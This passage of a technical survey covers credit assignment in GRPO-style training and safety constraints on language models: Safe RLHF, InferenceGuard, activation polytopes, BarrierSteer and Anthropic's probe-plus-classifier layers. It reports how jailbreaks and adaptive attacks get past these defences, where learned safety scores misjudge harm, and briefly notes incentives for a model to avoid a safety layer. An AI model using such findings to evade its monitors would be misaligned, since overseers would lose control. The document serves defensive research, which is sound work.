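If two of eight responses are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each correct response then has an advantage of about 1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. GRPO applies a response's advantage to every token in it. In the maths example, it would therefore penalise the good choice of method as much as the slip.

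Samineni and colleagues identify two assumptions behind this MDP: the state is just the sequence of past actions, and the training method divides the final reward evenly among the tokens. They argue that together these assumptions turn the MDP into a contextual bandit, in which writing tokens just builds one large action.

Their derivation then simplifies GRPO's objective in four steps:

1. They drop the penalty for departing from the reference model, which earlier work had found to have little effect.
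2. They assume that no token's probability has changed enough to trigger GRPO's limit on large updates.
3. Every token in a response has the same advantage, so they move it outside the sum over tokens.
4. They separate the correct responses in each group, which all share one positive advantage, from the wrong ones, which share one negative advantage.

The remaining formula raises the probability of the tokens in correct responses and lowers the probability of those in wrong ones. This closely resembles filtered iterative supervised fine-tuning, in which the model writes several responses, a program checks the answers, the model trains on the correct ones as if people had written them, and the cycle repeats. The standard version discards the wrong responses, so the researchers add a version that also trains the model away from them. This added version gives correct and wrong responses equal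 weight, whereas GRPO's weights depend on how many responses in the group are correct.

They compared the methods on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and on Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The table shows the percentage of test problems each model solved after training. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Model and test | GRPO | Filtered, correct only | Filtered, correct and wrong |
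|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B, GSM8K | 55.87 | 51.71 | 55.72 |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B, Countdown | 37.73 | 44.01 | 37.86 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 78.24 | 74.98 | 76.37 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 71.43 | 53.57 | 65.89 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 84.59 | 81.95 | 83.54 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Countdown | 55.96 | 56.92 | 54.91 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 92.1 | not tested | 91.5 |

The version with both kinds of response usually came within two points of GRPO, but it was more than five points behind on Countdown with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. On MATH-500, a maths test the models had not specifically trained for, the larger Llama model solved 49.4% of problems after filtered training and 34% after GRPO. So the methods are similar, but these results don't show that they are interchangeable.

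Samineni and colleagues also use their analysis to explain why models often write longer answers as GRPO training goes on. GRPO divides each response's advantage by its length, so it penalises long wrong answers less per token. A wrong answer with an advantage of −0.58 receives a penalty of 0.0058 per token if it has 100 tokens, and 0.00058 if it has 1,000. DeepSeek had instead presented the growing length as a sign that the model was learning to reason. In the Countdown experiment, wrong answers became much longer under GRPO and under the filtered method that used both correct and wrong responses, but not under the method that used only correct ones. The bias comes from GRPO's formula rather than from the MDP, and a variant called Dr. GRPO removes the division by length.

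### How much of the argument holds

Calling the simplified method supervised learning is partly a choice of terminology. In ordinary supervised learning, the model imitates examples that come from outside. Here the model writes its own examples, and training lowers the probability of the wrong ones. REINFORCE works in the same way, so the filtered method could equally be called a simple form of reinforcement learning. Samineni and colleagues themselves attribute the method's value to this sampling and filtering.

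They also suggest that such training may only refine abilities the pretrained model already has. The equivalence alone doesn't establish this, since repeated rounds of sampling and selection can make extremely rare answers common.

The even division of credit comes from GRPO, and the token-level MDP does not require it. *TPPO* (2026) points out that the values of a response's partial texts can differ even though its tokens share one final reward. In the maths example, the values were 0.5, 0.8, 0.1 and 0, regardless of how the training method used them.

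*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage if the only reward comes at the end and there is no discount. If one good step in the middle leads to the right answer, training reinforces an irrelevant opening as strongly as that step.

Responses that share a beginning are an exception. Suppose three of six responses open with the same words, and two of those three are correct. The shared words receive two upward updates and one downward update, so their total update reflects an average reward of two thirds. Once a response diverges from all the others, its remaining tokens receive only its own reward, so this rough form of credit assignment ends there. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) shows that GRPO thereby gives implicit rewards to individual steps, and reports that such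 overlaps are very frequent in practice.

### Rewards for single tokens

Two papers from 2024 had already argued for using the intermediate states. *DPO Meets PPO* (Zhong, Shan and colleagues, 2024) compares how many responses a learner must try before it finds the best one. If the vocabulary has A tokens and a response is H tokens long, a learner scored only on complete responses may have to try all Aᴴ of them. A learner scored on every token needs at most A^(ξ+1) tries (or Aᴴ if that is smaller), where ξ measures how hard the best response is to find.

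In the proof, a token's score is the logarithm of the probability that a strong language model gives it. The proof requires the strong model to write the best response with probability at least A^(−ξ), where A is the number of possible tokens. A response's probability never rises as it gets longer, so once a beginning falls below this threshold, the learner can discard all its continuations without trying them. With two possible tokens, a length of three and ξ = 1, four tries are enough instead of eight. With 100,000 possible tokens, a length of 1,000 and the same ξ, 10¹⁰ tries are enough instead of 10⁵⁰⁰⁰.

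The theorem assumes that somebody supplies the token scores and that no score is above zero. With positive scores, a bad beginning could still lead to the best response. The theorem also treats responses as unrelated, whereas a neural network can learn something about one response from another.

To get token scores in practice, Zhong and colleagues use direct preference optimisation (DPO). This method trains a model on pairs of responses of which people preferred one, without a separate reward model. DPO's inventors had derived it for the bandit description. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, derive it again for the token-level MDP. For the best policy π under the usual penalty for departing from the reference model, they show that

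β × log(π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)) = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s)

Here π_ref is the reference model, β sets the penalty's strength, and V is the value including the penalty. If a token earns no reward of its own, the right side is the change in value, which is the ideal credit from the maths example. So we can read a token's credit from how much more or less likely the trained model makes it than the reference model does. Real training only approximates the best policy, so the credit is approximate too.

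Rafailov and colleagues illustrate this with a summary of a post by someone who had asked for a salary of 38,000 to 45,000 dollars and was offered 38,000 for an entry-level job. In the summary, they changed the offer to 250,000 dollars and the job to a management position. Their model had trained only on preferences between whole summaries, yet its token scores changed mainly at the two false statements. They present this as an early qualitative sign and don't measure how often it works.

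Zhong and colleagues train a model with DPO, then use its token scores as rewards for Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way scored 27.00 on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general instructions, compared with 19.47 for ordinary PPO, after a correction for answer length. On a harder benchmark, it scored 20.3, compared with 16.2. The method matched ordinary PPO with an eighth of the data. These gains did not require people to judge single tokens, because the preference data compared only whole responses.

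### Estimating the value of a partial response

PPO is supposed to assign credit even without token rewards, because it trains a second network, the critic, to estimate state values. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hista and Numca*. They had the model complete about 5,000 partial responses to some 1,000 maths problems, 20 times each, and used the share of correct completions as the reference value for each partial response.

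GRPO in effect assigns every partial response the average score of its group. This estimate was off by 0.164 on average. The critic's best result was 0.161 on problems it had not seen and 0.152 on problems it had trained on. Its estimates were nearly identical to the group average, so PPO had learned almost nothing about what happens within a response. (No method could have reached zero. With 20 continuations, the reference for a true value of 0.5 is itself typically off by about 0.1.)

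This supports part of Samineni and colleagues' case, since even a method designed for MDPs behaved much like a bandit method. But Chen and colleagues also show that better estimates are possible. Their method, Numca, groups responses that have produced the same numbers so far and averages their final scores, which lowered the error to 0.136. Training with Numca worked better than plain GRPO on five of six maths tests, for example scoring 58.4% against 55.3% on a set of competition problems, and slightly worse on the sixth.

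On science questions, where numbers are rare, Numca was no better than the group average. The researchers therefore developed a more general method, Hista, which compares the network's internal representations of partial responses and shares scores among similar ones. They report more accurate values in every subject they tested, and better training results.

One can also estimate the values directly. VinePPO does this by stopping at points within a response, having the model write several continuations from each, and averaging their scores. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) reports that VinePPO outperformed PPO on two sets of maths problems. However, writing ten continuations from every token of a 1,000-token response would produce 10,000 extra texts. The paper also cautions that feeding the text back in may not reproduce the original computation exactly.

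Finer credit assignment has so far brought moderate gains, and most of these experiments used small models and problems with checkable answers. Still, the experiments show that the token-level MDP contains information that the bandit description leaves out. A safety layer that acts before a response is finished also needs this kind of information, because it must estimate the probability that a partial text will end in harm.

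### When someone else writes part of the text

In a conversation, the model writes a message, the user replies, and the model writes again. A language-model agent (a model that acts in a loop through tools) receives search results or error messages instead of replies. If the episode covers the whole exchange, its probability again contains factors for the world:

p(episode) = π(message 1 | prompt) × P(reply 1 | prompt, message 1) × π(message 2 | text so far) × …

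The program still appends the model's own tokens with certainty, but the transitions now also depend on replies whose probabilities nobody knows, like the road conditions in the adaptive-shielding experiments. The Markov property still holds if the state is the full text so far.

The bandit argument no longer applies in this case. A travel assistant that asks for a date will probably receive one, and can then search for flights. Its message influences what it must respond to next, so the exchange has several steps even if each message is treated as a single action. The assistant also couldn't choose all its messages in advance without doing worse, because the best second message depends on the reply. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) makes the same distinction, describing traditional preference training as a one-step problem and the training of agents as a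 POMDP with many steps.

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is the natural choice because the text may omit relevant facts. For example, an agent that deletes a folder changes the disk, but the conversation may never have shown what the folder contained. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) therefore has the agent choose each action from the history of observations and actions, while the hidden state changes at random.

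Other researchers model the same kind of task without this randomness. *AgentGym-RL* (2025) also uses a POMDP, but its transitions are deterministic. A shop's search page may always return the same products for the same query and stock. An agent that doesn't know the stock still cannot predict the result, so from its point of view the reply is uncertain either way. (A later section deals with what hidden states do to safety guarantees.)

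Uncertain replies also complicate credit assignment. Suppose an assistant offers a booking that 60% of customers would accept, and an accepted booking earns a reward of 1. The value after the offer is 0.6. It rises to 1 if the customer accepts and falls to 0 if not, although the assistant's words are the same in both cases. In Zhong and colleagues' derivation, random transitions add a term for this difference between the expected next value and the actual one. The term is zero when the model writes alone. When other people reply, a method that ignores the term would credit or blame the model for chance differences in their replies.

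Returning to an earlier state is also harder. A researcher can restore the text of a conversation, but sampling new continuations requires new replies from the user or a simulated user. Restoring the text also does not undo actions an agent has already taken, such as sending an email.

### What the description does not say about training

Text generation can be written as an MDP as long as the model adds tokens one at a time. Even a program that picked words by rolling dice would meet this condition, so we learn very little about a model from the fact that its writing can be described this way. The claim that pretraining teaches a model to maximise its return in this MDP would be much stronger.

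Pretraining has a different objective. In Yang and colleagues' formulation, developers adjust the network to maximise

log π(x₁) + log π(x₂ | x₁) + log π(x₃ | x₁, x₂) + …

averaged over an enormous collection of existing texts. One could call each term a reward for predicting well. But during pretraining, the next context comes from the collection, whatever the model predicted. A prediction has no effect on the text that follows, so the training cannot favour a token because it leads to an easier or more rewarding continuation. Maximising return in an MDP consists largely of choosing actions for such effects.

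Rafailov and colleagues show that every language model is optimal for some reward function in the token-level MDP, if the objective also includes a bonus for randomness. One such reward function scores each token by how much more likely the model makes it than the reference model does. Even a network with random weights that writes gibberish is optimal in this sense, so the result doesn't show that a model was trained on the reward function for which it is optimal.

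Reinforcement learning after pretraining adjusts a model towards higher expected reward, though it may not reach the maximum. If each episode is a single response, training can favour a token for its effect on the rest of that response, but not for its effect on the user's reply. If episodes also include user replies and tool results, training can favour messages for their effect on these. The incentives Langlois and Everitt described for avoiding a safety layer can then arise across several turns, if the layer runs during training and its interventions affect the reward.

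## How can a language model be held to a safety constraint while it writes?

Preference training rewards a language model for good responses but puts no limit on harmful ones. A constrained MDP can add such a limit by capping a safety cost. Researchers first applied these caps during training, and later while the model writes. Another trained network almost always computes the cost, so any guarantee applies only to that network's score.

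### A price on harm during training

People find it hard to pick the better of two responses when the more helpful one is also more harmful. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One response answers thoroughly, and the other refuses and mentions the legal risks. The researchers therefore asked crowdworkers to judge helpfulness and harm separately, and to label each response as safe or unsafe after checking it against 14 categories of harm. The workers agreed with each other more often on helpfulness (69.00%) and safety (66.53%) than on a single overall preference (61.65%).

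Dai and colleagues trained two models on these judgements. The reward model scores each response for helpfulness (R). The cost model scores it for harm (C), with positive scores for harmful responses and negative scores for harmless ones. Ideally, the language model would maximize R while keeping C at or below zero for every response. Reinforcement learning cannot easily enforce a condition on every possible response, so the researchers limited the average cost instead.

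To train under this limit, they used a Lagrange multiplier λ, which works like a price on harm. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) restates the method in one line. The language model maximises the average of

R − λ(C − d)

where d is the highest average cost allowed. The training program raises λ while the average cost is above d and lowers it when the cost is below. Suppose d is 0, a helpful but harmful response has R = 5 and C = 1, and a blander response has R = 4 and C = −1. At λ = 0.2 they score 4.8 and 4.2, so training favours the harmful one. At λ = 2 they score 3 and 6, and training favours the harmless one.

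The researchers applied three rounds of this training to Alpaca-7B, a small model that follows instructions. Before the second and third rounds, they looked for prompts that still provoked harmful answers and added them to the training set. According to crowdworkers, the share of harmful responses on the evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and the answers became more helpful. The researchers also tried seven fixed penalty weights for harm, between 0.01 and 100, but none worked as well as the adjustable weight. Very low or very high weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other.

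Safe RLHF changes the model's weights, so it trains safety into the model rather than adding a safety layer around it. Dai and colleagues, who proposed the method, recommend adding checks before and after the model.

### Why a limit on the average lets harmful responses through

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of two prompts whose responses have costs of −10 and 5. The average cost, −2.5, meets a limit of zero, but the second response is still harmful.

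When only the average cost is limited, a model can offset a harmful answer to one prompt with an overcautious answer to another, which Peng and colleagues call safety compensation. This happens because a negative cost raises the score R − λC. At λ = 1, a response with a cost of −10 gains 10 points for being far more cautious than it needs to be. In one experiment, Peng and colleagues started with a model whose average cost already met the limit, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training under the average limit did not make it any safer.

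The proposed remedy is to replace C with max(C, 0). The costs in the example become 0 and 5, and their average becomes 2.5, which exceeds the limit. Safe responses can no longer offset unsafe ones, and the average can reach zero only if the model never produces a response with a positive cost. The algorithm sorts each batch into safe and unsafe responses, then trains the model on the safe ones for reward alone and on the unsafe ones for reward minus the weighted cost. In the same experiment, this reduced the number of unsafe responses.

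*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) raises a different problem, that Safe RLHF does not guarantee the trained model will meet its safety limit. The paper's method aims to meet the limit with a high probability that the designer can specify in advance.

A model that meets a strict limit in training can still produce a harmful response. Its output layer gives every token a probability above zero, so every harmful text keeps some probability. Bringing that probability to zero requires discarding text while the model is writing. Methods that work at this stage leave the weights unchanged. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), for example, moves the trade-off between reward and cost from training to generation.

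### A budget that the text uses up

Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, limit the total cost of each response instead of the average over many. Their method, InferenceGuard, uses the token-level MDP, in which the state is the text so far, and adds the remaining safety budget z to the state. After each token, the program updates the budget:

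new z = (z − cost of the token) / γ

With a discount factor γ of 1, this is plain subtraction. Suppose a user asks how to deal with a noisy neighbour, and the budget is 10. The costs in this example are invented, and each word counts as one token.

| New token | Cost | Budget left |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | | 10 |
| You | 0 | 10 |
| could | 0 | 10 |
| threaten | 6 | 4 |
| him | 1 | 3 |
| with | 0 | 3 |

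If the next word is "violence", it takes 5 from the remaining budget of 3, leaving −2. If the model instead continues with "legal" (0) and "action" (1), 2 remains. The 6 deducted for "threaten" is not restored, although the finished sentence is harmless.

The program has to choose the second continuation, however helpful the first is. Ji and colleagues express helpfulness as a task cost, which is the reward with its sign reversed. The task cost keeps its ordinary value while z is above zero and becomes infinite once z reaches zero or less, though the actual program uses a very large number instead of infinity. This turns the constrained problem into an unconstrained one, with a single quantity to minimise and no weight λ to adjust.

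The method assumes that no token has a negative cost. Otherwise, harmless text could increase the remaining budget and offset harmful text in the same response. Dai and colleagues' cost model gives harmless text negative raw scores, so the scores would need clipping or shifting to meet this assumption.

Like the shield by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, InferenceGuard includes a safety level in the state. The shield's policy must divide that level among the possible next states, but InferenceGuard doesn't need to because each chosen token leads to exactly one new text.

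### Searching for text that stays within the budget

InferenceGuard looks for a good response in three steps:

1. The language model writes several candidate continuations, each a block of tokens.
2. The program scores the candidates by their expected task cost, and gives a large penalty to any that seem likely to exhaust the budget.
3. It keeps the best few and continues from them, until the responses are complete.

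The blocks matter because a program that picks one token at a time may detect the danger too late. In the example, the budget is still positive after "threaten him with", so a check at that point finds nothing wrong. Ji and colleagues left budget-tracking versions of two token-by-token methods out of their comparison because the budget did not affect which tokens were chosen until it ran out, and then these methods could not go back.

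Some cost models can score only finished responses. A search that uses one needs a forecast for each partial text, which is the kind of value estimate discussed in the previous section. Ji and colleagues train a small critic to make this forecast. Its inputs are the remaining budget and the language model's internal state, meaning the numbers the network has computed from the text so far. It estimates the probability that the budget will last to the end and the expected final task cost. They train the critic on responses generated by the unmodified language model, five for each training prompt.

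If the critic's predicted probability of staying within the budget is above 0.5, the program uses the predicted task cost as the candidate's score. Otherwise the candidate receives the penalty. A partial text with a 51% chance of staying within the budget therefore counts as safe until the program checks the real budget, once the response is complete. If every candidate fails, the program samples again and bans the tokens it has already tried at the same positions.

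### What the "almost sure" guarantee requires

Ji and colleagues prove that if the problem with infinite penalties has an optimal policy with finite expected cost, this policy stays within the budget almost surely, meaning with probability 1. The main reason is that any positive probability of exhausting the budget would add an infinite term to the policy's expected cost, making it infinite.

The theorem requires a policy that always stays within the budget, and such a policy may not exist. For most prompts, a short refusal would probably stay within the budget, as long as the cost model gives refusals a low cost. If every response to some prompt exhausted the budget, all policies would have infinite cost and the theorem would not guarantee anything.

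The theorem also applies to the exact optimal policy, which InferenceGuard only approximates, using a limited number of candidates and a critic that makes mistakes. If the language model writes only harmful candidates, InferenceGuard has no safe one to select.

InferenceGuard was tested with a budget of 10 on the 3,400 test prompts in the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset. It kept 91.04% of responses within the budget with Alpaca-7B, and 100% with Beaver-7B-v3, a model that had already had safety training. These were the highest rates of the methods compared. Methods that used a fixed penalty for harm often had a reasonable average harm score, but some of their responses exceeded the budget while others were more cautious than necessary. Another method, ARGS, could stay within the budget, but mostly by giving very short answers.

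### A response can pass the score and still be harmful

In these results, a response is "safe" if its total from the learned cost model by Dai and colleagues is at most 10. The search uses the same score as its constraint, so the 100% for Beaver-7B-v3 shows that the search met its target, but people might still judge some of the responses harmful.

The safety rate measured by a learned score can be much higher than the true rate. The cost model that Dai and colleagues trained on data from all three rounds classified about 86% of test responses correctly as safe or unsafe. Suppose a score has this accuracy for both harmful and harmless responses, and a language model writes 1,000 responses, half of them harmful. The score accepts 430 of the 500 harmless responses and 70 of the 500 harmful ones. A program that showed users only the accepted responses would have a safety rate of 100% according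 to the score, but 70 of the 500 responses shown, or 14%, would be harmful.

The same score accepts far fewer harmful responses when the language model writes fewer of them. If only 2.45% of the 1,000 responses are harmful, as in the final round of Safe RLHF, the score accepts about 3 harmful responses and 839 harmless ones, so fewer than 1 in 200 accepted responses are harmful.

This calculation assumes that the program picks at random among the accepted responses, but a search picks the one with the highest reward. Safe RLHF used separate judgements because harmful answers can be more helpful than refusals. If the cost model wrongly accepts a harmful answer, that answer may therefore also have the highest reward.

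Users can look for such errors on purpose. In a jailbreak, a user words a prompt to get an answer the model would normally refuse to give. Ji and colleagues have not yet analysed whether their guarantees would hold against jailbreaks, which they leave to later work.

### A polytope around safe activations

Other methods constrain the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Each layer represents the text so far as a list of numbers, often several thousand, called a hidden state. A method can change these numbers before the network chooses the next token. This requires access to the network's internals, and a constraint trained on one network's activations generally will not fit another's. Engineers therefore cannot keep the same constraint after retraining the network, though they could keep the drone's safety layer.

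Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, enclose the safe activations in a polytope, a region with flat sides. In two dimensions it could be a triangle. Each side, or facet, corresponds to one condition:

weights · features ≤ threshold

A small extra network layer computes the features from the hidden state, and the facets are flat in the space of these features. Training needs only texts labeled "safe" or "unsafe". It adjusts the facets so that safe texts meet every condition and unsafe texts break at least one.

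If a hidden state falls outside the polytope while the model is writing, the method searches for the smallest change that brings it back inside. It leaves hidden states that are already inside unchanged. Dalal and colleagues' safety layer, which Chen and colleagues cite as a template, applies the same projection to a motor force instead of an activation. Chen and colleagues approximate the projection with a few steps of numerical optimisation for each token.

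The researchers tested the method with HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, and nine ways of disguising the requests to get a model to comply. The table shows the average share of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | Without the polytope | With the polytope |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 12.92% | 0.26% |
| Ministral-8B | 55.77% | 3.25% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 27.57% | 11.81% |

Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, hardly changed. But the method made the model's output incoherent under many attacks, especially with Ministral-8B. Incoherent output is useless to an attacker, but a refusal would be better.

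Some facets specialised in particular types of harm without any labels for those types. One responded strongly to kidnapping and another to bullying. An ordinary neural network of the same size classified hidden states from Llama2-7B more accurately than the polytope (97.28% compared with 91.24%), but was less effective at correcting them.

The polytope was inspired by a theorem about constrained MDPs, which states that a cautious estimate of the safe policies can be learned from examples of safe behaviour. The theorem does not apply to the trained polytope, and Chen and colleagues offer no formal guarantee for the polytope.

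### Barriers learned by neural networks

*Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) introduces BarrierSteer, which replaces the flat facets with curved boundaries. It treats a trained classifier as a control barrier function, the kind of function used in an earlier section to keep a cart from hitting a wall. A small neural network computes a barrier value b from the hidden state, and b ≥ 0 means safe. The training data label only whole responses, so every hidden state in a harmful response counts as unsafe, even the states for its harmless opening words.

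When b is negative, the method replaces the hidden state's latest step, meaning its change since the previous token, with the closest step that satisfies

rate of change of b ≥ −α × b

Suppose the hidden state is a single number and b equals it. The state was 0.2 at the previous token and is now −0.5. With α = 0.01, the rule requires the new state to be at least 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 above the previous one, so the corrected state is 0.205. If the previous state had been −0.4, which is already unsafe, the corrected state would be −0.395, still unsafe. With α = 1, the two corrected states would be 0.7 and 0.1. So α controls how quickly the method moves the text out of the unsafe region.

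The calculation has a closed-form solution. In a test with Qwen2-1.5B, it took 2.40 milliseconds per corrected token, compared with about 191 milliseconds for the polytope with 100 optimisation steps. Engineers can also train separate barriers for different kinds of harm and combine them with a smooth minimum, which is positive only if every barrier value is positive. In a test with 14 categories, Qwen2-1.5B gave harmful responses to 22.77% of prompts without a barrier. A single barrier reduced this to 4.74% on average, and all 14 together reduced it to 0.86%.

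The next table shows results with α = 0.01, with the unmodified model's value before each arrow. The nine standard attacks are from HarmBench, and Tran and colleagues also used them to create training data. The adaptive attack, which tailors its prompts to the defended model, appeared only in the test. The last two columns show how often the model refused harmless requests and how many grade-school maths problems it solved.

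| Model | Standard attacks succeed | Adaptive attack succeeds | Harmless requests refused | Maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% → 0.0% | 70% → 53.0% | 28.0% → 32.0% | 74.2% → 73.7% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% → 0.8% | 74% → 19.6% | 20.4% → 21.0% | 64.2% → 62.6% |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1% → 1.3% | 72% → 1.6% | 41.6% → 43.4% | 20.9% → 20.9% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% → 0.7% | 62% → 24.8% | 27.6% → 29.4% | 24.9% → 13.0% |

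BarrierSteer stopped nearly all of the standard attacks, but an attacker who adapted to it still succeeded about half the time against Gemma-2-9B. That success rate had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points across training runs. Most of the results in the table support Tran and colleagues' claim that the models stayed useful, but Qwen2-1.5B solved only about half as many maths problems as before, although its general-knowledge score hardly changed.

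A larger α gives more protection but makes the model less useful. At α = 1, the adaptive attack succeeded against Qwen2-1.5B only 2.7% of the time. However, the model refused 77% of harmless requests, its general-knowledge score fell from 55.7% to 37.8%, and it solved 7% of the maths problems.

Tran and colleagues also tested the polytope, with much weaker results than Chen and colleagues had reported. With the polytope, attacks on Ministral-8B succeeded 23.9% of the time, and Llama2-7B showed no improvement. The test data may explain part of the difference. Tran and colleagues tested on harmful behaviours absent from the training data, whereas Chen and colleagues set aside a fifth of the attack texts for testing. A constraint that works for new wordings of a familiar request may not work for a new kind of request.

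Tran and colleagues prove that the correction satisfies the barrier condition and that, under a simple local model of how the hidden state moves, an unsafe state returns towards the safe region exponentially fast. The proof covers one small step at a time, not the network's behaviour over a whole response. They state that the guarantee depends on the learned barrier capturing the intended idea of safety, and that it applies to hidden states and not strictly to the text. The attack success rates also depend on a learned score, because another trained model classified which responses were harmful.

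### Keeping a distance from the boundary

An ordinary barrier function allows the hidden state to come arbitrarily close to the boundary, so a small error in the score or the correction can push it across. *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) adds a margin. It defines the clearance as a fixed threshold minus the toxicity score of the last token's internal representation, and requires the clearance to stay above the margin, which is 0.1 in the paper's experiment.

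To enforce it, they use a barrier Lyapunov function, a penalty that grows without limit as the clearance approaches the margin. One version is

penalty = log(clearance / (clearance − 0.1))

The penalty is about 0.41 at a clearance of 0.3, 1.10 at 0.15 and 2.40 at 0.11. Whenever the clearance is below a target, here 0.3, the filter requires the penalty to fall at a set rate towards its value at the target.

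The filter corrects the internal representation of the first token. This token affects the toxicity of the last one only indirectly, much as a cart's brakes change its position only by changing its speed. At each moment, the filter applies the smallest correction that satisfies the requirement, and a formula gives this correction directly.

Singh and colleagues prove that the clearance never falls below its starting value or the target, whichever is lower. The starting clearance must be above the margin and must not be shrinking too fast, so some prompts fall outside the guarantee from the start. The proof also makes strong assumptions about the network:

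- The representations change continuously as they pass through the network, whereas a real network has separate layers. The model also leaves out the random choice of tokens.
- The toxicity score is a smooth function with a nonzero slope wherever the filter operates.
- The first token always has enough influence on the last one, which engineers must check for the particular network.
- Corrections can be as large as necessary, and the filter updates them continuously.

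The experiment used a tiny transformer with two tokens, each a point on a circle. The toxicity score measured how far the second token pointed away from a fixed safe direction. Over 150 trials, the median of the smallest clearance in each trial was 0.340, compared with 0.080 for an ordinary barrier filter. Neither filter let the score cross the toxicity threshold. However, the clearance fell below the margin in 2 of the 150 trials, although the theorem rules this out. Singh and colleagues suspect this happened because the simulation updates the correction at intervals instead of continuously.

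The new filter's corrections were also about 56 times as strong as the ordinary filter's (24.2 compared with 0.43). The tiny transformer writes no text, so the experiment cannot show how much such corrections would reduce usefulness, and Singh and colleagues make no claim about deployed language models. In a further test, they added small adversarial disturbances to the corrections. The score crossed the threshold in 18% of trials with the new filter and 55% with the ordinary one. When they doubled the size of the disturbances, the figures rose to 65% and 78%.

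A margin can also allow for errors in the score if their size has a known limit. Many classifiers are not smooth, so Singh and colleagues suggest running the filter on a smooth approximation. If the approximation never differs from the original classifier by more than 0.03, a margin of 0.1 on the approximation leaves at least 0.07 on the original. A margin could cover the difference between a classifier and human judgement in the same way if somebody could show that this difference never exceeds some small number. An accuracy figure such as 86% doesn't establish this, because it is an average over test examples and doesn't limit how wrong the score can be on a single text.

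## What safety layers surround deployed language models, and are they shields?

The methods in the previous section change a language model's text while the model is writing it. Companies that offer models to the public commonly use a simpler protection called a classifier layer, a trained model that scores prompts, responses or actions for harm. If the score is too high, the program around the language model stops the response.

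Anthropic introduced Constitutional Classifiers for its Claude models in 2025. In the first version, one classifier checked the prompt and another checked the response, so the layer could miss an exchange that was harmful only when the two were read together. Anthropic trained the classifiers on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what Claude may help with. The rules allow help with chemistry homework, for example, but not with making chemical weapons. According to *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% but increased the computation required by 23.7%.

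### A cheap probe and a second classifier

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe the successor, which works in two stages:

1. While Claude processes the prompt and writes the response, a linear probe computes a harm score at each token from the model's activations.
2. If the score stays below a threshold, the response continues and no other check runs.
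3. If the score exceeds the threshold, the program sends the exchange to a second classifier. This is a separate small language model, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, that receives the prompt together with the response so far.
4. The program combines the two scores and stops the response if the result is too high.

The combined score is a weighted average:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

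A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. It divides the space of activations with one flat boundary, like a single facet of the polytope in the previous section, but it doesn't move the activations to the safe side.

The probe adds almost no computation because it uses activations the network already computes. For a model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. The program averages the score over recent tokens so that one token with an unusually high score is less likely to stop a harmless response.

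The two checks also make different mistakes. On a set of jailbreak attempts, the scores of two separate classifiers agreed more closely with each other than the probe's scores did with those of a separate classifier. Together, the probe and the Haiku-based classifier let fewer attacks through than either did alone.

### Where the figures come from

In December 2025, the researchers ran the system in a shadow deployment on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, recording its decisions without enforcing them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. The paper defines the latter figure as a proportion of all queries, so it includes correct refusals, although Anthropic calls it the refusal rate on harmless queries.

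The next table compares four designs, with costs relative to the first row. A serious failure is a jailbreak method that obtained answers to more than five of eight test questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. An automated grader judged the detail.

| Design | Computing cost | Serious failures found | Refusals on real traffic |
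|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and response | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The paper's headline 40-fold saving comes from comparing the last row with the second, the most expensive design. Part of that saving comes from newer classifier models and faster software rather than from the two stages. Anthropic estimates that the final system would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

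Anthropic compares the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with 0.38% for the original Constitutional Classifiers. But Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the original design refused only 0.073%, so most of the drop did not come from the new architecture. The final system refused slightly more than the two designs before it.

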